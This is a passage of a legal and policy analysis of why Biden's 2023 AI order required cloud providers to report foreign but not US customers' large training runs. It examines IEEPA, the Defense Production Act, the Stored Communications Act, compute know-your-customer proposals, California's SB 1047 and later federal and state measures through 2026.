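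IEEPA only partly explains where Biden drew the line. The statute depends on nationality, so a president could probably regulate the cloud contract of a French citizen living in San Francisco. The cloud-provider duty would have treated the same person as a US person, because its definition includes anyone located in the United States. Biden could have asked for somewhat more than he did, but he took the definition from the 2021 order.

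### Did the Defense Production Act stretch this far?

Biden's use of the DPA was open to challenge, even when applied to US developers. The act is meant to ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs. Section 705 lets the government gather information for that purpose, but is not a general power to investigate dangerous technology. A test of whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon looks more like safety regulation than a study of industrial capacity. Biden also defined a dual-use foundation model by the harm it could do, so a developer with no military customers would still have had to report.

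The objection is stronger against the permanent system that Commerce proposed in September 2024 than against its one-off survey. Under section 705, officials may use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Quarterly reports with no end date are harder to describe as a defined inquiry, especially because Commerce wanted to be free to ask about topics it had not listed.

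Commerce explained in the Federal Register why it was using the act. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could considerably improve these products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate the models' development.

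It justified the other topics in a similar way:

- An unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, so officials needed to know how developers had trained and tested it.
- An enemy might disable or manipulate a model, so they needed to know how well the developer protected it.
- Foreign adversaries might use these models to develop weapons. Red-team results would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

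Commerce also relied on the act's broad definition of "national defense", which includes homeland security, and on Congress's finding that US industry's international competitiveness affects its ability to support defence.

This is a good answer for training plans, computing clusters and security, which all affect what American industry can supply. It is weaker for the tests on biological weapons, whose results mainly describe a threat. Commerce had to connect those results to industry through investments the government might later decide to make. But the words "in his discretion" give a president wide latitude, and the proposal only required companies to provide information.

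On balance Commerce probably had the better argument, though Trump revoked the order before the September proposal became a rule that anyone could challenge.

Doubts about the DPA might also have made IEEPA more attractive for the cloud-provider duty. IEEPA expressly allows a president to demand records and reports on foreign transactions, so Commerce did not need to explain how cloud rentals affect the defence industry. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) groups IEEPA with the laws on foreign investment and exports as "sweeping powers to control foreign access" to AI models.

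### The order that Biden built on

The cloud-provider duty relied on a national emergency that President Barack Obama declared in Executive Order 13694 on 1 April 2015. The emergency concerned malicious cyber activity by people located wholly or substantially outside the United States. Obama responded mainly by blocking the property of those responsible, and he expanded the order in December 2016.

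Trump extended this response to cloud companies in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on 19 January 2021. In it, he described how foreign hackers rented US servers, carried out an attack, then moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence before investigators could obtain it through legal process. Foreign resellers made the hackers even harder to trace.

His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". O'Brien (2021) also claimed that abuse of US cloud services played a role in "every cyber incident" of the previous four years, including the attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the security firm FireEye. That can hardly be literally true, but it shows how seriously the administration took the problem.

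Trump ordered Commerce to propose two sets of rules. The first would require providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The second would let Commerce make providers refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for people in particular countries, if it found a link to malicious cyber activity. Neither dealt with AI. Biden kept the order when he took office, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*.

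Commerce began work on the rules with an advance notice on 24 September 2021, requesting public comments before it proposed a rule. It asked whether it could require checks on foreign customers "while minimizing the impact on U.S. persons", and whether providers would in practice have to apply the checks to "all customers". Commerce had therefore considered how the rules might affect American customers two years before Biden's AI order, and it wanted to limit that effect.

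Commerce received 21 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, respondents generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, although some thought skilled hackers would get around the checks. Most also worried about the cost. Respondents who supported identity checks did not necessarily support reporting what customers do. Still, these comments would have given Commerce some grounds for a less strict division between foreigners and Americans, but it kept the division.

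Biden reused much of this material in October 2023. In section 4.2(c) he found that "additional steps must be taken" to deal with the 2015 emergency, so he did not have to declare a new one. He took the definitions of a foreign person, a US provider and a cloud account from Trump's order. His list of the records that foreign resellers must keep on their customers nearly matches Trump's list for US providers, but omits the national identification number.

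Commerce then combined the two orders in its January 2024 proposal, which had the same title as Trump's order and the same docket number as the 2021 notice. The phrase "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person probably also came from Trump's order, which used nearly the same words for the accounts that Commerce could restrict. That phrase made it unclear when a provider would have to report a US company's run.

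The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its press release *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that Biden's order "builds on" Trump's. It also described its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which carried out a series of orders under IEEPA, all concerned with threats from abroad. The office had no comparable programme for American cloud customers.

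This history is the best evidence for why the duty stopped at foreign customers. It explains less about why Biden extended Trump's order instead of writing a broader duty from scratch. Time was likely one reason, because he gave Commerce only 90 days to propose the rules, and extending Trump's order let it use existing definitions, public comments and a declared emergency.

### The message to Congress

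A president who uses IEEPA must immediately report to Congress on the threat, the powers used and the reasons for using them. In his message to the Speaker, Biden discussed only subsections (c), (d) and (e) of section 4.2, which deal with cloud providers and their resellers. He left out the developer and cluster duties because they did not depend on IEEPA.

Biden told Congress that malicious cyber activities "continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat", which is the test in section 1701. He said the new requirements concerned foreign resellers and foreign persons who use US cloud products. He did not mention American customers or explain why he had excluded them.

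IEEPA also required Biden to report any foreign countries he was acting against and why, but he named none. The duty would have applied equally to customers in Canada and China, so he was not using it to single out rival countries. The message is consistent with the view that Biden was adding to a programme about foreigners in general and had no reason to discuss anyone else.

### What the reports were for

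The two duties also had different purposes. Commerce wanted to learn from the developer reports what American companies could build and whether the armed forces and their suppliers could rely on it. Cloud providers could have told Commerce little about either.

Commerce wanted the cloud reports to show who the customers were. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that foreign hackers could rent large clusters to train models that "assist or automate" their attacks. This had raised concern about "the identities of entities" behind some training runs. The government would not have needed a cloud provider to identify a US developer that was already filing reports under its own name.

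Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary of Commerce who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, described the same purpose in the bureau's press release when it published the proposal, saying it "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, supported the goal of stopping foreign actors from exploiting US clouds for malicious activity but identified "multiple deficiencies" in the means.

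One problem with this explanation is that a model that can automate cyberattacks is dangerous whoever trains it, so nationality is a poor guide to the risk. Biden had partly dealt with this in the developer duty, under which US companies would report any tests of whether their models could find and exploit software flaws. Those reports would have given officials better information about the cyber risks of American models than a cloud provider could, but the information would have come only from the developer.

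The other problem is that a hacker who rents a few servers under a false name is not going to train a model with 10^26 operations. The foreign customers who could afford a run that size were large companies and governments. Developers such as Mistral and ByteDance would have been far more typical subjects of these reports than the hackers Estevez described.

The bureau probably had a wider interest in foreign AI development, since its press release also mentioned the "potential national security risks associated with frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced ones. If so, the administration was partly using the fight against hackers as a legal basis for collecting information it wanted for other reasons. That would explain why Commerce defined the reportable models by their usefulness in cyberattacks, since IEEPA did not let it use the 2015 emergency for any other purpose.

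### Whom Commerce could reach

A US developer has offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States, so Commerce can send it questions and go to court if it refuses to answer. A foreign developer may have none of these. But if it rents computing power from a US provider, Commerce can reach the provider, which knows the customer and can close the account. Under this explanation, Commerce would have asked developers directly where it could and gone through their providers where it could not. The two duties would therefore have covered different developers and would not have served as a check on each other.

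The statutes fit this explanation fairly well. IEEPA covers dealings by any person, or in any property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". A US cloud company clearly qualifies, and so do servers located in the US. Foreign resellers might not, which would explain why their reports had to go through US providers.

The legal difference between US and foreign developers was smaller than this explanation suggests. Under section 705 of the DPA, the government can ask for a court order in any district where a person "is found or resides or transacts business". A foreign developer that rents thousands of chips in Virginia arguably transacts business there. Commerce might have obtained an order against it, so the main obstacle was enforcement.

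The order's wording is also hard to reconcile with a plan for each duty to cover what the other missed. Under such a plan, Biden's drafters would presumably have limited the developer duty to US companies, but they wrote only "companies". Commerce didn't add that limit until September 2024, more than ten months after the order.

By then, Commerce may have seen foreign developers as a matter for its cloud proposal, but it did not present the cloud reports and developer reports as two halves of one system. The near-perfect division between the two duties could easily have come from two programmes with separate aims, one about American industry and one about foreign customers.

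There is little evidence that anyone deliberately protected US developers from a second report. Biden based the cloud-provider duty on a statute about foreign transactions and the developer duty on a statute about American industry. That choice was enough to produce this result, even if he never decided against cross-checking US developers.

### Where the law stands in 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept the national emergency on which the cloud-provider duty depended. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a White House notice dated 24 March, extended the emergency for a year beyond 1 April 2026. The notice lists the orders issued under the emergency and marks Biden's as revoked, but not Trump's own Executive Order 13984 from 2021, so he evidently regarded that order as still in force.

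A president could therefore bring back the duty to report foreign training runs without declaring a new emergency. Commerce might try to restore it under Trump's 2021 order alone, which lets the department use IEEPA's powers to carry out the order's purposes. But that order is about identity checks and restrictions on accounts. A cloud company could object that reports on AI training go beyond it, so a new presidential order would be safer.

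The Supreme Court has since read IEEPA more narrowly. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it held six to three that the act does not allow a president to impose tariffs. The government had argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed partly because none of the other powers in the same clause raises revenue.

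This reasoning does little to weaken a reporting duty for foreign customers. IEEPA explicitly includes the power to require reports, but never mentions tariffs. The Court also described IEEPA's other powers as including "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description fits a US cloud company renting machines to a French developer well, but not one renting them to a Californian company.

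The decision would make it harder to extend the duty to American customers under IEEPA. A president might once have relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a case from the Iran hostage crisis in which the Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorise President Jimmy Carter to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, but upheld the suspension anyway. It reasoned partly that Congress had accepted broad presidential action in this area. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2026 the Court called that case "exceedingly narrow", so a president could not count on the Court to again uphold an action that IEEPA's text does not authorise.

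Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance, especially one that nobody had previously found in an old law. The other three thought the doctrine unnecessary, so this part of the opinion is not binding. A company could still cite it against new uses of either IEEPA or the DPA, but the argument would be hard to make against quarterly reports from a few developers and cluster owners.

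IEEPA has another limit that could matter even for foreign customers. A president may not use the act to "regulate or prohibit" the import or export of information in any format, with some exceptions for items under export control. A foreign developer could argue that the model weights it downloads from a US server are information. The limit does not mention investigating or reporting, so a duty to report the run would probably survive that argument. A rule requiring providers to cut off resellers that failed to report would be easier to challenge, because it would stop some customers from using the servers.

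## Could cloud providers have been made to report US customers too?

Commerce could probably have obtained cloud providers' records on large US customers, but not through the automatic reports it proposed for foreign ones. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without the customer's consent or legal process such as a subpoena. Commerce could have complied by requiring providers to keep records and then subpoenaing those records.

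Researchers proposed checks on domestic customers in October 2023, the month Biden signed Executive Order 14110. California's legislature passed a bill that included such checks in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### A small step from the cluster duty

The Defense Production Act (DPA) already let Commerce question cloud companies about their machines. A company with a large enough cluster had to report it, regardless of who used it. Asking which customers had rented most of the cluster would have added one question to that report.

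The statute's wording supports requiring cloud providers to report US customers. As Commerce noted in the Federal Register, it lets the government obtain information from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and it does not require a foreign interest. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated this power to Commerce, so Commerce did not strictly need Biden's AI order to mention customers.

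Commerce could also have tied the question to its stated purpose of counting the US companies able to build dual-use foundation models, because a list of cluster owners leaves out developers that rent them. The act also covers information needed for its own "enforcement or the administration". The developers' reports would have been compulsory under the act, so comparing them with a provider's records looks like enforcement.

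The general doubts about using the DPA for AI reports are weaker here, because rental records describe industrial capacity and red-team results on biological weapons hardly do. *Governing Through the Cloud* still argues that the act's power to assess industry "falls short of establishing ongoing channels of information sharing and verification", and that the government would probably need new legislation. But the paper is discussing a broader scheme, in which providers would also monitor customers and sometimes cut them off. The DPA would probably have let Commerce ask providers about large rentals, but limited how it could do so. Commerce would have been on firmer ground with occasional surveys of defined scope than with quarterly reports that had no end date.

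### The Stored Communications Act

The most serious obstacle was 18 U.S.C. 2702(a)(3) (reproduced by FindLaw), which prohibits a provider of a "remote computing service" from knowingly giving a customer's records to "any governmental entity". The law defines such a service as computer storage or processing provided to the public over an electronic communications system.

Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that this closely matches Commerce's definition of Infrastructure as a Service. Richard Salgado had run law enforcement and information security at Google, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They concluded that the law appeared to prohibit the reports Commerce wanted on foreign customers, and that Commerce had not acknowledged the problem. BSA and SIIA (2024) raised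 the same objection.

The critics were all writing about foreign customers, but the law protects customers of any nationality, so it does not explain why Biden left out US customers. If the critics were right, the law was an obstacle to reporting both foreign and US customers.

Salgado and Litt gave two reasons why Commerce could not simply rely on the president's emergency powers. An executive order or regulation cannot override a statute, and courts would normally follow the Stored Communications Act, which is later and more specific than the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The DPA would have been no better, since it dates from 1950 and its power over "any person" is just as general. Although Congress added the authority for industry studies in 2003, it did not mention communications or cloud records.

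The law's exceptions would not have helped much either. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group that works on technology policy, noted that the emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A declared national emergency over foreign hacking does not meet that test, and neither would an ordinary training run in California.

#### What a subpoena could have obtained

The government can still get customer records through legal process. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(c)(2), an agency can use an administrative subpoena, which it issues without first going to a judge, to get basic details such as the customer's name and address, how long the customer has used the service, the types of service used, and the means and source of payment. A statute must authorise the subpoena, and the DPA does. The DPA lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", but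 the Stored Communications Act allows only the subpoena for these records.

The list does not include the amount of computing, though officials checking a developer's report would most want to know how many chips it had rented and for how many hours. Commerce could have argued that "types of service" includes the size of a reserved cluster. If a court disagreed, the government would have needed a warrant or a court order, and to get the order it would have had to show that the records mattered to an ongoing criminal investigation. Wilfully failing to file a developer report was a crime, so prosecutors could have opened such an investigation, but only if they had some reason for suspicion.

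The same limit applies to a one-off survey. Commerce's survey rules make answers compulsory, but a questionnaire doesn't count as a subpoena, so a public cloud provider asked to name the company using a particular cluster could have refused until it received a subpoena.

#### Other ways around the limit

The law allows a provider to disclose records if the customer consents. Commerce could have told providers to include that consent in every contract above a certain size. A customer might have argued that consent is not genuine when the government makes it a condition of renting the machines, and Commerce would have had to persuade a court otherwise.

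Going through the developer would have been safer, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider gives the government but not what it gives its own customer. Commerce could have required each developer to attach a signed statement from its provider showing the number and type of chips and the dates of the rental. A developer could forge such a statement, but that would be riskier than leaving a figure out of an email. The method would not have worked for a developer that filed nothing.

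Commerce could also have asked for totals without names. For example, a provider might have reported that three customers each rented more than 28 million H100 chip-hours in a quarter, the minimum for 10^26 operations at full speed. If only two developers had told Commerce that they trained with this provider, officials would have known to ask about a third customer. That customer might have been running finished models, but a subpoena could have identified it. Totals would have been less useful for a cluster with a single tenant, because the law might protect a figure that describes an identifiable customer.

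| Method | Effect of the Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|
| Provider automatically reports a named customer | Barred unless the customer consents or Congress changes the law |
| Provider keeps records and answers subpoenas | Allowed for basic details; doubtful for the amount of computing |
| Developer attaches its provider's usage statement | Allowed, because the customer supplies its own records |
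| Provider reports totals without names | Probably allowed if the totals do not identify a customer |

CDT saw no problem under the act with making providers keep records. SIIA separately objected that providers who logged customers' internet addresses for the government would be using a "pen register", a device that records who communicates with whom and is illegal to use without a court order. The pen register law has exceptions for running a service and for users who consent, and cloud companies already keep such logs for security. Officials also would not have needed internet addresses to check how much computing a known US developer had rented.

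### The Fourth Amendment

A US cloud customer would have had a weak claim that its provider's reporting violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no protected privacy interest in the bank's records of his account. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend that reasoning to a phone company's records of a customer's movements, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A company's bill for renting chips may reveal its commercial plans, but it is much closer to a bank record than to a record of someone's movements.

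The cloud company could also have objected on its own behalf, since the records belong to it. The strength of that objection would have depended partly on how much data the government demanded. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large domestic cash transactions. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over monthly data on their hosts. The judge objected that the law demanded a huge amount of data and gave the companies no chance to contest a demand before complying.

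A duty that applied only to rentals large enough for a run of 10^26 operations would have been more like the bank rule. It would have covered a few very large business accounts, and a provider that received a subpoena could have challenged it in court before complying. The Fourth Amendment would therefore have given Commerce good reason to keep the duty narrow, but it probably would not have prevented a narrow duty.

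### What researchers proposed

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting the rules that require banks to identify their clients. Cloud companies would check any customer, American or foreign, whose computing exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount of computing used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, so that the scheme would apply to only a handful of models.

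Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could track each customer's running total. They would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim acknowledged that a developer's total compute use might be two to four times what the training itself required, because developers also run experiments. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without any single run being that large.

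One aim of having cloud providers report US customers was to help the government verify the voluntary safety and security commitments that seven leading AI companies had made earlier in 2023, though the scheme would have done this only indirectly. If the government made the commitments mandatory, providers could ask customers to confirm that they followed safe development practices. But a provider that cannot see a customer's tests has to take the customer's word for them. It could much more reliably verify who the customer was and how much computing power they rented.

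Under the scheme, providers would have reported only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile and kept records on the rest for later investigations. Egan and Heim listed possible signs of high risk, including a place on a US sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than leading models normally needed. Only the last of these might have applied to an established US company, so officials would not have routinely received a second report on well-known US developers.

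The legal basis was the weakest part of Egan and Heim's proposal. They suggested using Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers, or a new executive order if that was not enough. Trump's order covers foreign customers and depends on IEEPA, so it could not have supported checks on purely American accounts. A new order would have needed a different statute, such as the DPA.

They also pointed to banking as a warning. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Cloud companies might also have failed to report if Commerce had relied on their goodwill.

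#### Providers as a check on developers' reports

Heim and seven co-authors dealt directly with Biden's order in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They called cloud companies the government's "natural partners" for checking developers' reports, and proposed several additions:

- Providers would identify US developers of the most advanced models as well as foreign ones, and collect information that could be used to validate the developers' reports.
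- They would measure large customers' computing and work out whether it was going into training. To protect privacy, they might contact the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.
- They would exchange limited information with each other to find customers who split a run between several clouds.
- The government would gain the power to make providers stop a run or refuse machines to a developer that had broken the rules.

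The second of these would have had the provider do the checking, whereas the reports Commerce proposed on foreign customers would have given officials two reports to compare. The provider would have needed to know what its customer had told Commerce, which the DPA treats as confidential. Commerce could simply have given each developer a receipt to show its provider. The provider could then have seen whether a customer with enough chips for a reportable run had filed anything, though not whether the figures were right. The provider would have needed the customer's consent or legal process under the Stored Communications Act even to report a suspicion.

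The authors partly answered the industry's complaint that providers cannot tell what a rental is for. They expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside internet. They interviewed six commercial providers and learned that providers often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

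A provider would first list the few machine configurations on which anyone could train such a model. It would collect examples of different kinds of work on those machines, then set rules or train software to recognise each kind. When a customer used one of the configurations, the provider would ask what the machines were for, compare the answer with the automatic classification, and investigate any mismatch.

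The authors cited a study in which software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that the test conditions were simpler than a commercial data centre, and that a 5 percent error rate might still be too high when a mistake leads to a report to a regulator. The error rate matters less if very few customers are involved. A provider with 20 customers of that size would expect about one error, and its staff could look into every doubtful case. A customer that disguised its work would be harder to catch, although the disguise would make its training less efficient.

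The paper also doubted that developers could easily avoid the threshold by splitting a run. It expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer might need more than ten providers to keep every part below the threshold. A run of 10^27 operations or more would need that many. But a developer could split a run of 2.5×10^26 operations among three providers, and a few cloud companies had enough machines for that.

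*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes customer checks in a much stricter plan, under which governments could stop all training above a set amount of computing. The checks would help block runs as well as verify reports about them.

### California's bill

California came closest to turning these ideas into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, whether their customers were American or foreign. It used the same minimum speeds for a cluster as Biden's order.

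The duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this mainly meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each later use of that size;
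- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the machines, with dates and times;
- be able to promptly shut down the machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

The operator would have had to keep records for seven years and provide them to California's Attorney General "upon request". Fines for breaking these rules would have been at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

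Developers separately had to submit an annual statement of compliance to the same Attorney General, report safety incidents to that office within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. One office could therefore have received information about a US developer from the developer, its auditor and its cloud provider, which neither of Commerce's proposals would have achieved.

Even so, the bill would not have produced two matching reports on each training run. The developer's first statement was due within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, not when training began, and it did not have to include the number of operations. The operator had to report only if the Attorney General asked. The Attorney General could have asked for "appropriate records of actions taken under this section", which might mean the customer's details or only evidence that the operator had carried out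 its checks.

The narrower reading would have fit better with federal law. The Stored Communications Act also applies to state agencies, so a California official would have needed a subpoena or other legal process to get a customer's records from a public cloud. The legislature allowed for such conflicts by exempting cases where federal law overrode the new rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists the bill as defunct.

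### Objections to reports on US customers

#### Privacy

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) worried that cloud companies would demand passports or green cards to check who was American, and then keep copies to satisfy auditors. Collecting these documents could expose journalists and dissidents, and the stored copies would attract hackers.

This objection works well against identity checks on every customer, but much less well against reports on the largest training runs. A customer that can afford 10^26 operations is almost certainly a company, and much of the reported information would be about its business rather than anyone's private life. California's bill let operators ask companies for corporate contact details in place of an individual's.

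A duty to report customers of all nationalities would have removed one privacy problem, because providers would not have needed to find out whether a customer was American before reporting a training run. They would still have needed to find this out for the separate rules against foreign hackers.

#### Trade secrets

Several cloud companies compete with their own customers. Google, for example, rents machines to Anthropic and also makes Gemini. If Anthropic had to tell Google the start date and size of its next large run, Google could learn about a rival's plans. SIIA called information about customers' models "extremely sensitive and confidential" and thought customers would be unwilling to share it.

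Commerce could have avoided much of this problem by asking only for what the provider already knew from its bills, such as the type and number of chips and the dates of the rental. The developer would have told Commerce directly what the machines were for, so the provider would have learned nothing new about its customer. The DPA's confidentiality rules would have protected what Commerce received. The provider's report would have been less detailed than the one proposed for foreign customers, but more independent, because the provider would not have copied its figures from the developer.

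#### Cost

SIIA estimated that the identity checks in the January 2024 proposal could cost US cloud companies $2.5 billion a year. Banks had spent $25 billion, or about 5.2 percent of their revenue, on similar checks in 2019, and SIIA applied that percentage to $48.6 billion of cloud revenue.

Banks' costs for checking clients are a poor guide to the cost of reporting large US cloud customers, because banks check millions of clients, while only a handful of cloud customers could train a model above the threshold. Egan and Heim expected low costs for this reason, and noted that a company training a model like GPT-4, at an estimated $50 million, could afford the paperwork. BSA pointed out that providers would have to verify all their customers to find the foreign ones. If so, they would already have had the US customers' details, and adding those customers to the training reports would have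 cost little more.

#### Business moving abroad

SIIA and other industry groups warned that customers would leave US clouds to avoid the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* also took this risk seriously and argued that reporting would need international agreement to work in the long run.

The risk of developers moving to foreign clouds was smaller for US developers than for foreign ones. A US developer that moved would still have had to file its own report, so it would have avoided only the cloud provider's report. SIIA's fear that the cloud rules might disrupt the EU-US data transfer agreement also mainly concerned foreign customers.

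A US developer could instead have avoided the second report by buying its own machines. Few would have spent billions of dollars just to avoid a report, but the duty would have been uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented, would have faced an outside check, while Google, Meta and, from late 2024, xAI could have trained on their own machines without one. Egan and Heim thought companies might also have to keep records of their internal computing, which the government would probably need additional authority to require. Such records could help an inspector but would not be independent of the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for companies that use their own machines.

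#### Little to learn

Commerce thought at most 15 companies were above its thresholds, and people in the industry could name most of them. Commerce could have questioned or inspected each one without setting up a new reporting system.

But officials can know who the developers are without knowing what they have trained. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report about themselves. Commerce had sent its January 2024 survey only to companies it had already identified, so a new developer that quietly rented its machines might never have received it. A rule for all customers would also have covered some companies that both of Commerce's proposals missed, such as a Cayman Islands company training models from an office in San Francisco.

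The gain would still have been modest. Of the three models that outside estimates put above 10^26 operations, xAI trained two on its own machines, so no cloud provider could have reported on those two. With so few cases, Commerce could have obtained most of the benefit by requiring providers to keep rental records for several years and subpoenaing those records when a developer's report looked wrong. Automatic quarterly reports from providers would mainly have added early warning of a large US customer that Commerce did not know about.

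### Laws and proposals since 2025

In 2025 California adopted a narrower law, *SB 53*, which makes developers publish safety information and report serious incidents. It keeps the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but not its customer checks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also puts its duties on developers.

At the federal level, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The order requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their abilities in cyberattack and defence, not on the computing used to train them. The order does not require anyone to report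 a training run or a cluster, and it gives cloud providers no role in checking developers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also describes a memorandum of 5 June in which the president told defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on data-centre security. This work could include information sharing and joint testing, but its purpose is to protect the facilities rather than to find out what customers do in them.

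The Remote Access Security Act, as the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, would let Commerce apply export controls when foreign persons use controlled technology, such as advanced chips, over the internet. Commerce could then require cloud companies to get a licence before renting such chips to certain foreign customers. They would not need one to rent the same chips to a US developer, so the bill, like the cloud-provider duty in Biden's order, covers foreign customers but not American ones.
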